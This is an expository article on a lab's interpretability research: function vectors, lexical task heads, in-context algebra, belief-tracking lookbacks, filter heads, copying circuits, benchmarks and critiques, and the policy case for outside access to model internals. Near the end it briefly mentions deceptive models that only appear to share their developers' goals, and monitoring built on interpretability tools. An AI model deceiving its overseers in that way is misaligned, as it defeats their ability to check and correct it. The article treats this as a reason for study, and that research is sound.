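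Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored every head both as an induction head and by the indirect effect that Todd and colleagues had used. In seven models, the top 2% on one score shared no heads with the top 2% on the other. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. They then replaced the outputs of selected heads with averages taken over many tasks, and tested the models on 19 tasks that they hadn't used to pick the heads.

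Removing function-vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Removing induction heads also seemed to hurt, but the two scores are correlated, so some of the removed heads performed both functions. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with over a billion weights did about as little damage as removing random heads. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

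They attribute most of the disagreement with the 2022 work to how it measured in-context learning, which was by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads did matter more in models above 345 million weights. Copying may help there because long texts repeat names and phrases. For tasks like antonyms, the removal experiment is the best evidence that models use function-vector heads in normal operation, at least up to 7 billion weights.

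Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through training. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed later, but none went the other way. They guess that copying is an easier skill that helps a model learn the more abstract one.

### When the task comes as an instruction

People usually tell a chatbot what to do instead of giving examples. An instruction such as "The antonym of up is" specifies the same task as a list of antonym pairs, but Guy Davidson and others found in 2025 that instructions and examples produce function vectors through mostly different sets of heads.

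In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for something that the two kinds of prompt do share. The team, mostly from Brown University, included Todd and Bau. The researchers applied the logit lens to the outputs of individual heads and found some that decode to words describing the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" on antonym prompts. They called these lexical task heads and studied them in 13 models on 17 tasks.

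In their main model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, 73% of the lexical heads for a task were the same whether the task was given through instructions or examples. The definition of a lexical head is generous, though, because a head qualifies if just one of the ten words it promotes most is on a hand-made list for the task in at least 10% of prompts. The team varied these thresholds and also tried lists written by language models, which picked out comparable heads.

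The causal test is more convincing. The researchers took the heads' average outputs from one kind of prompt, scaled them up, and inserted them into prompts containing only one word. Outputs from instruction prompts and example prompts had similar effects, while outputs from a related task had much weaker ones. Depending on the task, the insertion recovered between 10% and 90% of performance.

These heads also help explain why rewording a prompt can change how well a model does. One Llama model's accuracy on antonyms varied by up to a factor of four between prompts for the same task. Prompts that succeeded tended to activate the lexical heads more strongly, and boosting these heads fixed some of the failures. An ambiguous example can cause weak activation. "Hwasong-6: North Korea" could pair a missile with its maker or with its country. After that example, the model answered "America" for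 the Bluesmobile, the Dodge car in *The Blues Brothers*, and the heads for "country" were more active than usual.

Yang and colleagues found that the lexical heads barely overlapped with the top 20 function-vector heads in the same Llama model. So a function vector is only one way a model represents a task. The lexical heads are easier to interpret, which could make them more useful for diagnosing a failed prompt. But the method would miss any task that the model doesn't represent in words.

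Function vectors also work more reliably in some models than in others. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that antonym vectors scored 0.96 in an instruction-trained Gemma 2 model and 0.88 in a base version of Mistral. But vectors for capitalizing a word scored 1.00 in Gemma and 0.06 in Mistral, and those for capital cities scored 1.00 and 0.48. A vector that works well in one model is therefore weak evidence that the same task will have a good vector in another.

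### Algebra with symbols that have no fixed meaning

All of these tasks draw on what the model learned in training. The antonym vector works because GPT-J already represents "up" and "down" in some way, so the examples only have to indicate which relation to use. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a model symbols whose meanings change with every prompt, so the model can't rely on meanings it learned in training. Bau describes this work as extending function vectors to purely symbolic learning.

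The symbols stand for elements of mathematical groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, subject to a few conditions. For example, the hours 0, 1 and 2 on a three-hour clock form a group under addition, in which adding 1 and 2 gives 0. If $b$, $k$ and $m$ stand for 0, 1 and 2, this appears in the prompt as "km=b". In the next prompt, $k$ might stand for 2, or for a rotation of a square. Each sequence mixes facts from one or more groups, and the model has to predict the result of a combination from the earlier facts.

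The team trained a transformer with four layers and eight heads per layer on sequences of 200 such facts, using 16 symbols. Its accuracy became almost perfect, even when the fact being tested appeared nowhere else in the sequence in either order. It was also almost perfect on eight-element groups it hadn't seen in training. Its accuracy collapsed on arbitrary combination rules that don't form a group, which suggests that it had learned to rely on the properties of groups.

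The researchers proposed five strategies that could produce the right answers:

- Copying: "km=b" appeared earlier, so the answer is $b$.
- Commutative copying: "mk=b" appeared earlier. This works on a clock, but in some groups the order matters.
- Identity: "kb=k" shows that $b$ changes nothing, so "bm=" must give $m$.
- Cancellation: in a group, combining $k$ with different elements always gives different results. If "kb=k" and "kk=m" have appeared, "km=" can only give $b$.
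- Association: the model chains several facts together to derive a new one.

They wrote a program for each strategy and ran the programs in order, each on the sequences that the earlier ones couldn't solve. They also built test sequences that isolated each strategy. The first two columns below are averages over prompts of different lengths, and the last is for prompts of 50 facts. All figures are percentages.

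| Strategy | Share solved, ordinary sequences | Share solved, no copying possible | Model's accuracy on test sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 67.9 | – | 100.0 |
| Commutative copying | 12.1 | – | 98.0 |
| Identity | 4.2 | 28.7 | 99.0 |
| Cancellation | 2.7 | 39.1 | 97.0 |
| Association | 3.6 | 16.9 | 60.2 |

On sequences where copying was impossible, the programs together solved 84.7% and the model solved 87.3%. The 2.6-point gap probably understates how much remains unexplained, because the programs' total treats association as fully learned, and the model has only partly learned it.

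The team intervened in the model to test whether it used these strategies. One head in the last layer does most of the copying. Inserting its output from a sequence with a copyable answer raised the probability of that answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head's output raised it by more than 0.08. When the researchers added a false fact that matched the question, this head promoted the false answer along with the true one.

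The model uses two heads to solve identity problems. One promotes both symbols in the question. The copying head, reversing its usual effect, suppresses the symbol that earlier facts show to be the identity. For "bm=", where $b$ is the identity, the first head promotes $b$ and $m$ and the copying head suppresses $b$, which leaves $m$. The team could produce this behaviour on questions with no identity element by pushing the activations in one direction and adding a false identity fact to the prompt.

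For cancellation, they found one set of directions in the last layer's attention output that represents which symbols belong to the group and another for which symbols the facts have ruled out. Swapping the first set between two sequences changed the answer as predicted 99.8% of the time. But they found these directions by training them to have this effect, so Wang and Veitch's warning about searches that succeed too easily applies here too. Probes separately support the result for group membership, since they could identify from those directions which symbols belonged to the group.

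Earlier studies trained transformers on arithmetic in which each token always stood for the same number. Those models arranged numbers in periodic patterns, like positions on a circle, and used the patterns to calculate. In this model, a symbol can't have a lasting position, and the team instead found rules about the relations between symbols. The training task can therefore change the kind of method a model learns, even when the mathematics is similar.

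*In-Context Algebra* also explains more of how a model gets its answers than the function-vector work did. A function vector triggers the antonym task, but Todd and colleagues didn't trace how later layers get from "up" to "down". In the algebra study, they could trace much of the computation, though only in a small model that does nothing but algebra. It's still unknown whether large language models use the same strategies on unfamiliar symbols. The algebra model learned to copy shortly before it mastered identity and cancellation, much as many of Yin and Steinhardt's function-vector heads started out as induction heads.

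## What has the lab's newer work found, and how well does it hold up?

A function vector can start a task, but the model still has to find the word it needs. Three of the lab's later studies examine that step. Each tries to describe, from start to finish, how a language model uses its prompt to do one task: reporting what a story character knows, picking an item from a list, or copying a word.

Two studies from 2024 led up to this work. Hernandez and others studied how a model gets from the vector for a person to the vector for the instrument that person plays. The layers in between are highly nonlinear, but for relations like this one their combined effect was often close to a single matrix multiplication, which the team could estimate from as little as one example. Bau takes this to suggest that the vector for the person already contains the information about the instrument. Prakash and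 others studied entity tracking, which means keeping track of which thing has which property. Fine-tuning made a model better at this, but the components responsible were already there before fine-tuning. Inserting activations from the fine-tuned model into the original model improved the original's entity tracking.

The newer studies depend on how an attention head chooses which tokens to draw from. At the current token the head computes a query vector $q$, and at each token $i$ so far it computes a key vector $k_i$. The share of attention that token $i$ receives is

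$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. A token gets a large share when its key matches the query well.

### What Bob knows about the bottle

In a typical story from *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must answer a question about what one of them believes a container holds. Bob believes the bottle holds beer but has no belief about the cup, so under the prompt's instructions the correct answer about the cup is "unknown". The team mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered about 95% of these questions correctly. They ran each experiment on 80 examples that the model had answered correctly.

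They propose that the model labels characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first container and beer the first drink. They call these labels ordering IDs, and the model uses them in three steps:

1. At the token "beer", the model stores the IDs of Bob and the bottle, together with the ID "first drink".
2. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model brings their IDs to the last token of the prompt. An attention head matches them with the copies stored at "beer" and retrieves "first drink".
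3. A later head matches "first drink" with the token that has this ID and retrieves the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call each match a lookback. The process resembles a computer program following a pointer to an address in memory. It suits a model that processes the story before the question, because the model can use the same labels for whichever question follows.

### An answer that is wrong in both stories

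The researchers tested the third step with two versions of the story. In the first, the question is about Carla's cup, and the right answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the other, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last token from the second version into the first. If that state contains the word itself, the model should now answer "tea". If it contains only the label "first drink", the model should answer "beer", which is the first drink in the first version but the wrong answer in both.

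When the researchers copied the state at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to fetch the word between layers 52 and 56.

The researchers used other swaps to locate the earlier steps. Exchanging the hidden states at the two drinks, using a version with the sentences in reverse order, flipped the answer in layers 33 to 38. Exchanging the states at the characters and containers flipped it in layers 20 to 34, but only if the researchers held the states at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the new labels should reach both the stored copies and the question, so the two still match and the answer stays the same. When the researchers tested this, the answer rarely changed.

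A mistaken account would probably not predict all of these results correctly, including the intervention that should have no effect. The main effects also appeared when the team swapped whole hidden states, without any training. Wang and Veitch's warning about searches that succeed too easily therefore applies only to a further step, in which the team trained a mask to find which directions in the hidden state carry each label.

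### When one character can watch another

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should know about the coffee. To see how the model uses such a sentence, the researchers copied hidden states from a story where one character can see the other into a story where that character can't. Changing the states at the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23. Changing those at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither change worked alone, but making both together worked at every layer from about 10 onwards.

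A lookback would explain the gap. If the sentence and the question each hold a copy of a label, changing only one copy breaks the match. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the model uses this match to retrieve the ordering ID of the character being watched, but stories with two characters aren't enough to determine whether they are right.

"Tracking beliefs" somewhat overstates some of these results. In the first set of experiments, Bob and Carla can't see each other, so the model can answer by tracking who filled which container, without representing beliefs. The visibility experiments come closer to testing belief tracking, but their characters either know what a container holds or don't, and are never mistaken about it.

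The team also tested the model on BigToM, an existing benchmark that includes false beliefs. They found the label for the answer in nearly the same layers (33 to 51), though in different directions of the hidden state. They couldn't repeat every experiment because BigToM's stories are more loosely structured. They saw the same overall mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Many smaller models can't do the task reliably, so their explanation applies only to models that can. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, got 31% of the visibility questions right.

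### Moving "is a fruit" to another list

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025), Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a list of items followed by a request, such as finding the fruit. At the last token, certain attention heads in the middle layers attended mostly to the fruit. The team saved one such head's query vector and inserted it into a run with a different list and a request for a vehicle. The head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list. Since the team had changed only the query vector, it must carry the condition "is a fruit".

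Changing one head often didn't change the answer, because other heads still picked out the vehicle. So the researchers gave every head an on-off switch and trained the switches on 1,024 examples to make the model choose the fruit while using as few heads as possible. This left 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total. Replacing their queries made the model prefer the fruit to every other item on the list in 86.3% of 512 test examples.

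The team had selected the heads using types of object, but the same heads also carried other conditions:

| Condition | Model chose the matching item |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.3% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
| Country of a landmark | 57.6% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4.1% |

These heads evidently filter by meaning rather than sound. The middling scores may partly reflect what the model had recalled about each item, since prompts meant to elicit the relevant facts raised the scores by about 10 points.

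To test whether the query carries only the name of a particular fruit, the team took queries from prompts whose lists contained no fruit, and the transfer still worked 80% of the time. They also tested the keys, which the query is matched against, by swapping those of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78.3% of cases. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" gave a query for "fruit or vehicle" that worked 65% of the time.

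To test whether the model needs these heads, the researchers blocked them from moving any information from the list to the last token. They selected the heads again for each task. The table shows the model's accuracy on questions it had previously answered correctly.

| Task | Heads blocked | Filter heads blocked | Random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select an item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Select an item, multiple choice | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
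| Select the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Select the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The heads are essential for selecting an item, but without them the model can still mostly count matches or check whether any exist. The word "general" in the paper's title therefore applies more to subjects and formats than to operations.

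### When the question comes first

Putting the question before the list reduced the transfer rate to nearly zero. The model can then check each item as it processes the list, and the team hypothesized that it stores a flag at the items that match.

To test this, they combined hidden states from several runs. The hidden states for each item came from runs with different questions, chosen so that only one item matched the question in its own run. They also inserted the final hidden states from a run with another question. The flagged item matched neither that question nor the one in the prompt, yet the model consistently chose it when the final states were inserted in the early to middle layers. When the question came after the list, the planted flag had little influence.

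Filter heads remain partly active when the question comes first. Queries saved from such prompts and moved to prompts with the question last still worked 39.8% of the time. The model has two ways to reach the same answer, and which one it uses depends largely on the order of two sentences. An explanation of the model's behaviour in one format may therefore be wrong for another.

### Two ways to copy a word

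Induction heads copy one token at a time. This is enough to repeat a string of nonsense, but not to turn a three-token word into a two-token one, as translation often requires. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words.

The team used words such as "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained some random tokens and then "waxwing", followed by the same random tokens and a final "w". In a damaged version, different random tokens replaced the whole first half, so the model had nothing to copy. The team then restored one head's output at the token just before the final "w" and measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" after the "w". An ordinary induction head would promote "w" at the restored token, because "w" comes next. A head that promotes "ax" from there is affecting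 the prediction two tokens ahead, probably because it carries the whole word.

Each head's score is its average indirect effect over 1,024 names and phrases from CounterFact. A parallel test with random tokens measured how well each head copies just the next token. The team also checked whether some heads copy any two tokens in a row. For random tokens, the largest effect two tokens ahead was at most a third as large as for real words and names.

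The two kinds of head attend to different parts of a word. When Llama 2 is about to copy "windowpane", its token-copying heads attend to the first piece, "window", while its concept-copying heads attend to the last piece, "ane". The attention to the last piece fits the causal tracing results, which showed an early site at a name's last token.

Next the researchers disabled each kind of head by replacing its output with an average. They gave the models lists of ten words followed by the same words translated, replaced by synonyms or antonyms, or repeated. Without concept heads, Llama 2 did worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Without token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still do the other tasks. It needed only one of the two kinds to copy English words.

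The two removals together are more informative than either alone, because damage to a network can hurt performance for many reasons, but here each removal spared the task that the other ruined. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama 2 kept the meaning of a sentence it was copying but reordered phrases and left some out. Llama 3, asked to copy a Python loop, wrote an equivalent one-line expression instead. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that led one patient, described in 1966, to read "canary" as "parrot".

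Removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b, one of the four models tested, and the contrast was weaker for single-token words.

### Changing the word or changing the language

Concept heads seem to carry meanings that aren't tied to one language. The team had a model translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, then inserted the outputs of its concept heads into a second run, in which the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest when the team inserted the outputs of about 80 heads.

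They did the same with function-vector heads, moving the heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one. The model still translated the same German word, but into English instead of Russian. At least in these translation prompts, the function-vector heads therefore determine the output language, while the other set of heads determines which word is translated.

The two sets partly overlap. In both Llama models the highest-scoring concept head was also the highest-scoring function-vector head, and the two scores were weakly correlated in every model. Some of the top concept heads in OLMo-2-7b started out as token copiers, much as Yin and Steinhardt found for function-vector heads, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia.

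### Comparing the methods themselves

Each of these studies uses tests designed for its own hypothesis, so it is difficult to say whether one method finds mechanisms better than another. Researchers also haven't settled which parts of a network an explanation should use. Attention heads and neurons can each have several functions, so an explanation built from them may be hard to interpret. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use smaller units called features, which a sparse autoencoder extracts by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They connect the features that affect a behaviour into a circuit, the part of the network that carries out the behaviour. In one application, a person reviewed the features behind a classifier's decisions and marked those irrelevant to its task. Switching those off made the classifier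 work better on new kinds of data.

A year later, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) published *MIB*, a shared benchmark that tests methods on four tasks: choosing the right name in a sentence about two people, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Bau and three others at Northeastern are among the authors, so the benchmark isn't an outside check on the lab.

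The first half of the benchmark scores circuits. The evaluators keep the activations inside a proposed circuit, replace everything outside it with activations from a different input, and measure how much of the behaviour survives:

$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a logit difference, $\mathcal{C}$ the circuit, $\mathcal{N}$ the whole model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything replaced. A value of 1 means the circuit behaves like the whole model. Large circuits find this easy, so the benchmark computes $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and measures the area between the resulting curve and 1:

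$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)\big|\,dk$$

where $k$ is the share of connections kept. Lower is better. A second score rewards circuits that help the model do the task.

The best method overall was a form of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection instead of patching them one at a time. On the names task in Llama 3.1, it scored 0.01 (lower is better), compared with 0.74 for random circuits. On the harder science questions, it scored 0.22, slightly worse than a simpler version, which scored 0.18.

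Exact activation patching, which the estimates are meant to imitate, did surprisingly badly in some tests. Mueller and colleagues trained one model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each method separated the circuit's connections from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Exact patching scored 0.28 and the best gradient method 0.81. They had used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, but they also point out that it changes one connection at a time and can miss the combined effect of several. Causal tracing had the same problem when it restored single MLP layers.

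The second half tests methods for finding where a model holds a particular quantity. In 17 + 25, for example, the units produce a 1 to carry. If researchers replace the part of an activation that holds the carry with its value from 30 + 47, which has none, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The table gives the percentage of such predictions that were correct, averaged over layers. One method, distributed alignment search, trains new directions in the activation to fit the hypothesis. The others select from existing neurons or from features made by a sparse autoencoder.

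| Quantity | Model | Trained directions | Neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice | Gemma 2 | 76 | 63 | 54 |
| Position of the right choice | Llama 3.1 | 74 | 69 | 55 |
| Carried 1 | Gemma 2 | 31 | 33 | 32 |
| Carried 1 | Llama 3.1 | 54 | 47 | 38 |

The trained directions did best overall, as expected, because that method learns from the hypothesis it is testing. The position of the right choice is an ordering ID like those in the Bob and Carla stories, so the upper rows extend part of the lookback account to smaller models and a different task. Every method did poorly on the carry, and these models may not add the way schoolchildren do.

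On the benchmark, autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons, which raises doubts about circuits built from such features. However, the benchmark tests only quantities that researchers named in advance, while Marks and colleagues want features mainly for finding mechanisms nobody anticipated.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found what looked like brain activity related to the people's emotions. They had tested so many points in the brain that some seemed active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI researchers get similar false positives from networks with random weights, which can't have learned anything.

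In one experiment, probes used the activations of the language model BERT to predict whether a film review was positive. They did far better than chance at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Word embeddings passed through random layers still preserve a good deal of information about which words a review contains, which is enough to predict its sentiment fairly well. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which in many settings scored about as well on random transformers as on trained ones.

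The proposed remedy is to run the whole method on $B$ randomized networks and count how many score at least as well as the real one. If that number is $r$, the estimated probability of such a score arising without any learned mechanism is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + r}{B + 1}$$

Twenty randomized networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, and researchers don't have to train any of them.

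A harder problem remains when the network has learned something. Suppose two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Setting B to zero leaves the output correct, so A looks like the whole mechanism, but setting A to zero instead makes B look like the whole mechanism. No amount of data from such removals can decide between the two accounts. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which couldn't happen if B were the whole mechanism. The same test on B rules out the account involving only A.

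That last test inserts a value from a different input, as the lab does in its patching experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that such swaps are better than removals at telling explanations apart, but warns that two incompatible explanations can both pass them. It also argues that a component's indirect effect is a well-defined number but doesn't establish that the mechanism is located in that component, a distinction that applies to the dispute over ROME.

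### Which of these objections the lab's controls answer

The filter study's result depends on which heads the researchers choose. Replacing the queries of 79 random heads never moved the condition, and blocking them barely affected accuracy. But these heads came from a trained network, so this comparison doesn't test the same thing as one with randomized weights. A better response to the salmon objection is that the selected heads also worked for professions, which the researchers hadn't used to choose them. Heads selected only because of chance patterns in fruit and vehicles would probably not have done so.

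The lookback study has a stronger defence because its swaps had to produce one specific wrong answer in some layers and a different one in others. A random network would be unlikely to output "beer" just when a swap was meant to produce it. In the dual-route study, each set of disabled heads serves as a control for the other.

None of this rules out another explanation that makes the same predictions. In stories with two characters, for instance, "first" might mean a position in a count or just "earlier than the other one", and researchers would need longer stories to tell which. The filter study shows that parallel routes are a real problem. If the team had used only prompts with the question last, they would have found one well-tested mechanism and no sign of the model's second one.

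### Is a full mechanism worth the effort?

Some of the largest interpretability teams have become less interested in explanations this complete. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a "pragmatic" turn towards concrete safety problems on which they can measure progress. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in "Interpretability team priorities update". His team now favours safety work that could be useful within 18 months. It had found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, and was having more success with tools that turn activations into readable text. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitoring on these tools, though it doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

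Bau's lab still describes the internal structure of networks as "a grand and fundamental research question", with practical uses to follow. Prakash and colleagues are optimistic that researchers may one day recover the full algorithms behind other abilities too. They also argue that trying to do so matters for safety, because a model that deceives people well can't be caught from its answers alone, and catching it requires knowing what deception looks like inside the model.

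The lab's results so far support the pragmatists on one point, because it took a whole study to work out how a model picks a fruit from a list, and the explanation changed with the order of the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues say such findings don't make models safer without further work. But their study did produce a small tool. A query vector for "is an animal" can classify other activations without training. The team also suggests using filter heads to spot false statements in ordinary text, and offers a few examples.

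Research with a practical goal needs controls too. A monitor can score well on a benchmark for the same reason the film-review probes did, and only a comparison with a randomized network would reveal this.

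## Why does the lab say academics need to see inside the largest models?

Most of the lab's experiments on language models involve reading or changing activations, and the companies with the strongest models let outsiders do neither. Bau considers this a danger to the public as well as an obstacle to research. He has made this argument in three short policy texts: a blog post, *The Right Kind of Openness for AI* (March 2024); a memo, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (July 2024); and a submission to the White House, *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (March 2025). He wrote the submission with Tom McGrath of Goodfire, Sarah Schwettmann of the nonprofit research lab Transluce and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT.

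### The argument

None of these texts lays out the argument step by step, but together they make three claims:

- The largest models do things that smaller ones can't, so studying small models isn't enough.
- A model's outputs don't explain why the model produced them.
- A few companies can't foresee every problem that their models will cause.

Bau concludes that scientists outside the companies need access to the internals of the largest models. This conclusion depends on two claims, that a model's outputs don't explain it and that the companies can't foresee every problem. If only the first were true, somebody would have to look inside the models, but the companies could do that themselves. The second is a reason for outsiders to examine the models too, though they could perhaps do so by sending prompts if outputs were enough to explain a model.

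Bau's main argument concerns problems that companies can't foresee. In the blog post, Bau says the industry is expert at creating AI but "pitifully unequipped" to understand it, and that the long-term risk comes from this ignorance. The memo adds the idea of resilience, the capacity to keep adapting to challenges nobody anticipated. Bau thinks most safety work tests for problems that people can already name. Resilience requires many people with different interests to be able to investigate new problems as they appear. *Creating Resilience in AI*, a page on the Bau Lab's policy work, calls on society to invest in the science of why AI goes wrong, the technical means to fix it, and a culture in which people expect to control it.

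The argument also depends on the mostly undefended assumption that looking inside a model works well enough to be worth the trouble. Bau and colleagues write that with the right tools "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach", but the lab's own detailed explanations each cover one narrow task, which doesn't justify that confidence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. They agree that tests of behaviour can miss serious failures, such as a model that only appears to share its developers' goals, but they say it isn't clear that current methods for studying internals are suitable or sufficient for catching them. Bau could reply that the methods are immature partly because so few people can try them on the strongest models, which is a reason to hope for progress but not evidence that it will come.

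### Inspection without copying

Bau calls the choice between "open" and "closed" AI a false dichotomy, and the lab doesn't simply ask companies to publish their weights. He accepts that published weights invite misuse, as companies with closed models argue, but disagrees that the only answer is a service that hides the internals. He also agrees with advocates of open release about the benefits of transparency and competition, but thinks they are wrong to assume that publishing the weights will bring those benefits.

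The memo's example of what can go wrong is Stable Diffusion, the image generator whose weights Stability AI released. People used it to make fake pornography and images of child sexual abuse. By then so many people had copied the model that the company had no practical way to stop them.

Bau proposes a middle path, in which the researcher sends an experiment to the machines that hold the model and gets back the results, but never receives the weights. The 2025 submission uses the term "computational transparency" for this ability to inspect and alter a model's internal calculations. The table compares the three arrangements.

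| | Closed service | Published weights | Inspection without copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the 2025 submission | OpenAI, Anthropic | Meta, DeepSeek | NDIF |
| What outsiders can do | Send inputs and read outputs | Inspect, change and copy the model | Inspect and change its calculations as it runs |
| Who holds the weights | The company | Anyone who downloads them | The company or a trusted host |
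| Can the company withdraw the model? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who needs powerful hardware | The company | Every research group | The host |
| Are training data and methods public? | No | Usually not | No |

The arrangement in the last column has a drawback that the texts don't discuss at length. Scientists who use a shared service depend on its host, whereas they could study a downloaded model for years without anyone's permission. The memo proposes neutral hosts with no stake in the results, beginning with the NSF-funded service. Neutrality also matters to businesses that adapt large models for their own products, because they don't want to show their data to a developer that might become a competitor.

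When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented NDIF, it gave no access to proprietary models such as GPT-4 or Claude. They wrote that companies could technically adopt the same approach while keeping their weights secret, and encouraged them to do so.

### The case put to the White House

The two texts from 2024 are mainly about safety. In the 2025 submission, Bau and colleagues make the same proposal in terms of national advantage. They compare interpretability to biochemistry, arguing that the leading drug companies succeed by understanding the chemistry of living things rather than guessing at medicines. They also compare the closed AI companies to AOL, which once controlled internet access for millions of Americans and lost out to firms that made the open web easier to use.

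The four authors ask the government to provide lasting funding for interpretability research, including NDIF. They also want the standards agency NIST to set up a working group on computational transparency and model security, and the NSF and the departments of energy and defence to set aside computing power for interpretability research. All four work in interpretability or closely related fields, and some would benefit directly. Bau runs NDIF, McGrath co-founded a company that develops interpretability methods, and Transluce audits AI systems under contract.

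As part of that evidence, Bau and colleagues warned that research on the internals of "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, was concentrating on a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1. They thought OpenAI's reasoning models were better, but OpenAI let nobody outside the company examine their internals. They added that Meta was the only American company releasing large models openly.

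The claim about Meta was too strong even in March 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI had published the 314 billion weights of its Grok-1 model a year earlier, and Nvidia had released a model with 340 billion weights in June 2024. The claim is even less accurate now, because OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models in August 2025, the larger with about 117 billion. Scientists therefore no longer need a Chinese model to study the internals of a reasoning model.

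The broader complaint has held up better. In late 2026 the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still closed.

### How far the research lags behind the models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tried to measure the gap between the models that exist and the models that researchers study. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability. They removed surveys, papers without experiments on models, papers from before 2019, and papers that studied only closed models, custom-built models or designs other than transformers. That left 184 papers. For each one, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25%.

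Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored above 40%, although more capable open-weight models were available. The gap in size had also widened. In 2019 and 2020 the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in a research paper, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

These numbers come from the reference list of a single survey. Some models, mostly older ones related to BERT, had no MMLU score, so the researchers estimated one from models of similar size. They left out papers that studied only closed models, so the count covers research on open-weight models and misses most of what companies do with their own models. The count also doesn't explain why researchers chose small models. Some had no suitable hardware, but others may have wanted a model simple enough to analyze.

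The count is more than two years old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one since. More recent surveys offer only general judgments. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) says much of the detailed work still focuses on small and mid-sized models and narrow tasks. It says models with 70 billion weights or more will probably be harder to study, because they have more components that can combine in more ways and because each output may depend on many attention heads. The lab has moved from GPT-2 XL to models as large as the 405-billion-weight Llama it used in its lookback study.

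The gap the team measured also differs somewhat from the one criticized in the policy texts. Anyone may download a very large open model, but few can run it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a model with 530 billion weights that needs a terabyte of graphics memory, spread over several machines, before an experiment can begin. Bau puts the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion weights. A shared service can solve that problem with money and engineering. Studying the internals of a closed model requires the company's consent, and the survey of 184 papers doesn't show what science loses without that access.

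### Would smaller models do?

Academics could study small models instead of large ones if both worked the same way. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite several papers as evidence that some abilities appear only in the largest models. But in one of those papers, Rylan Schaeffer and others argue that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests.

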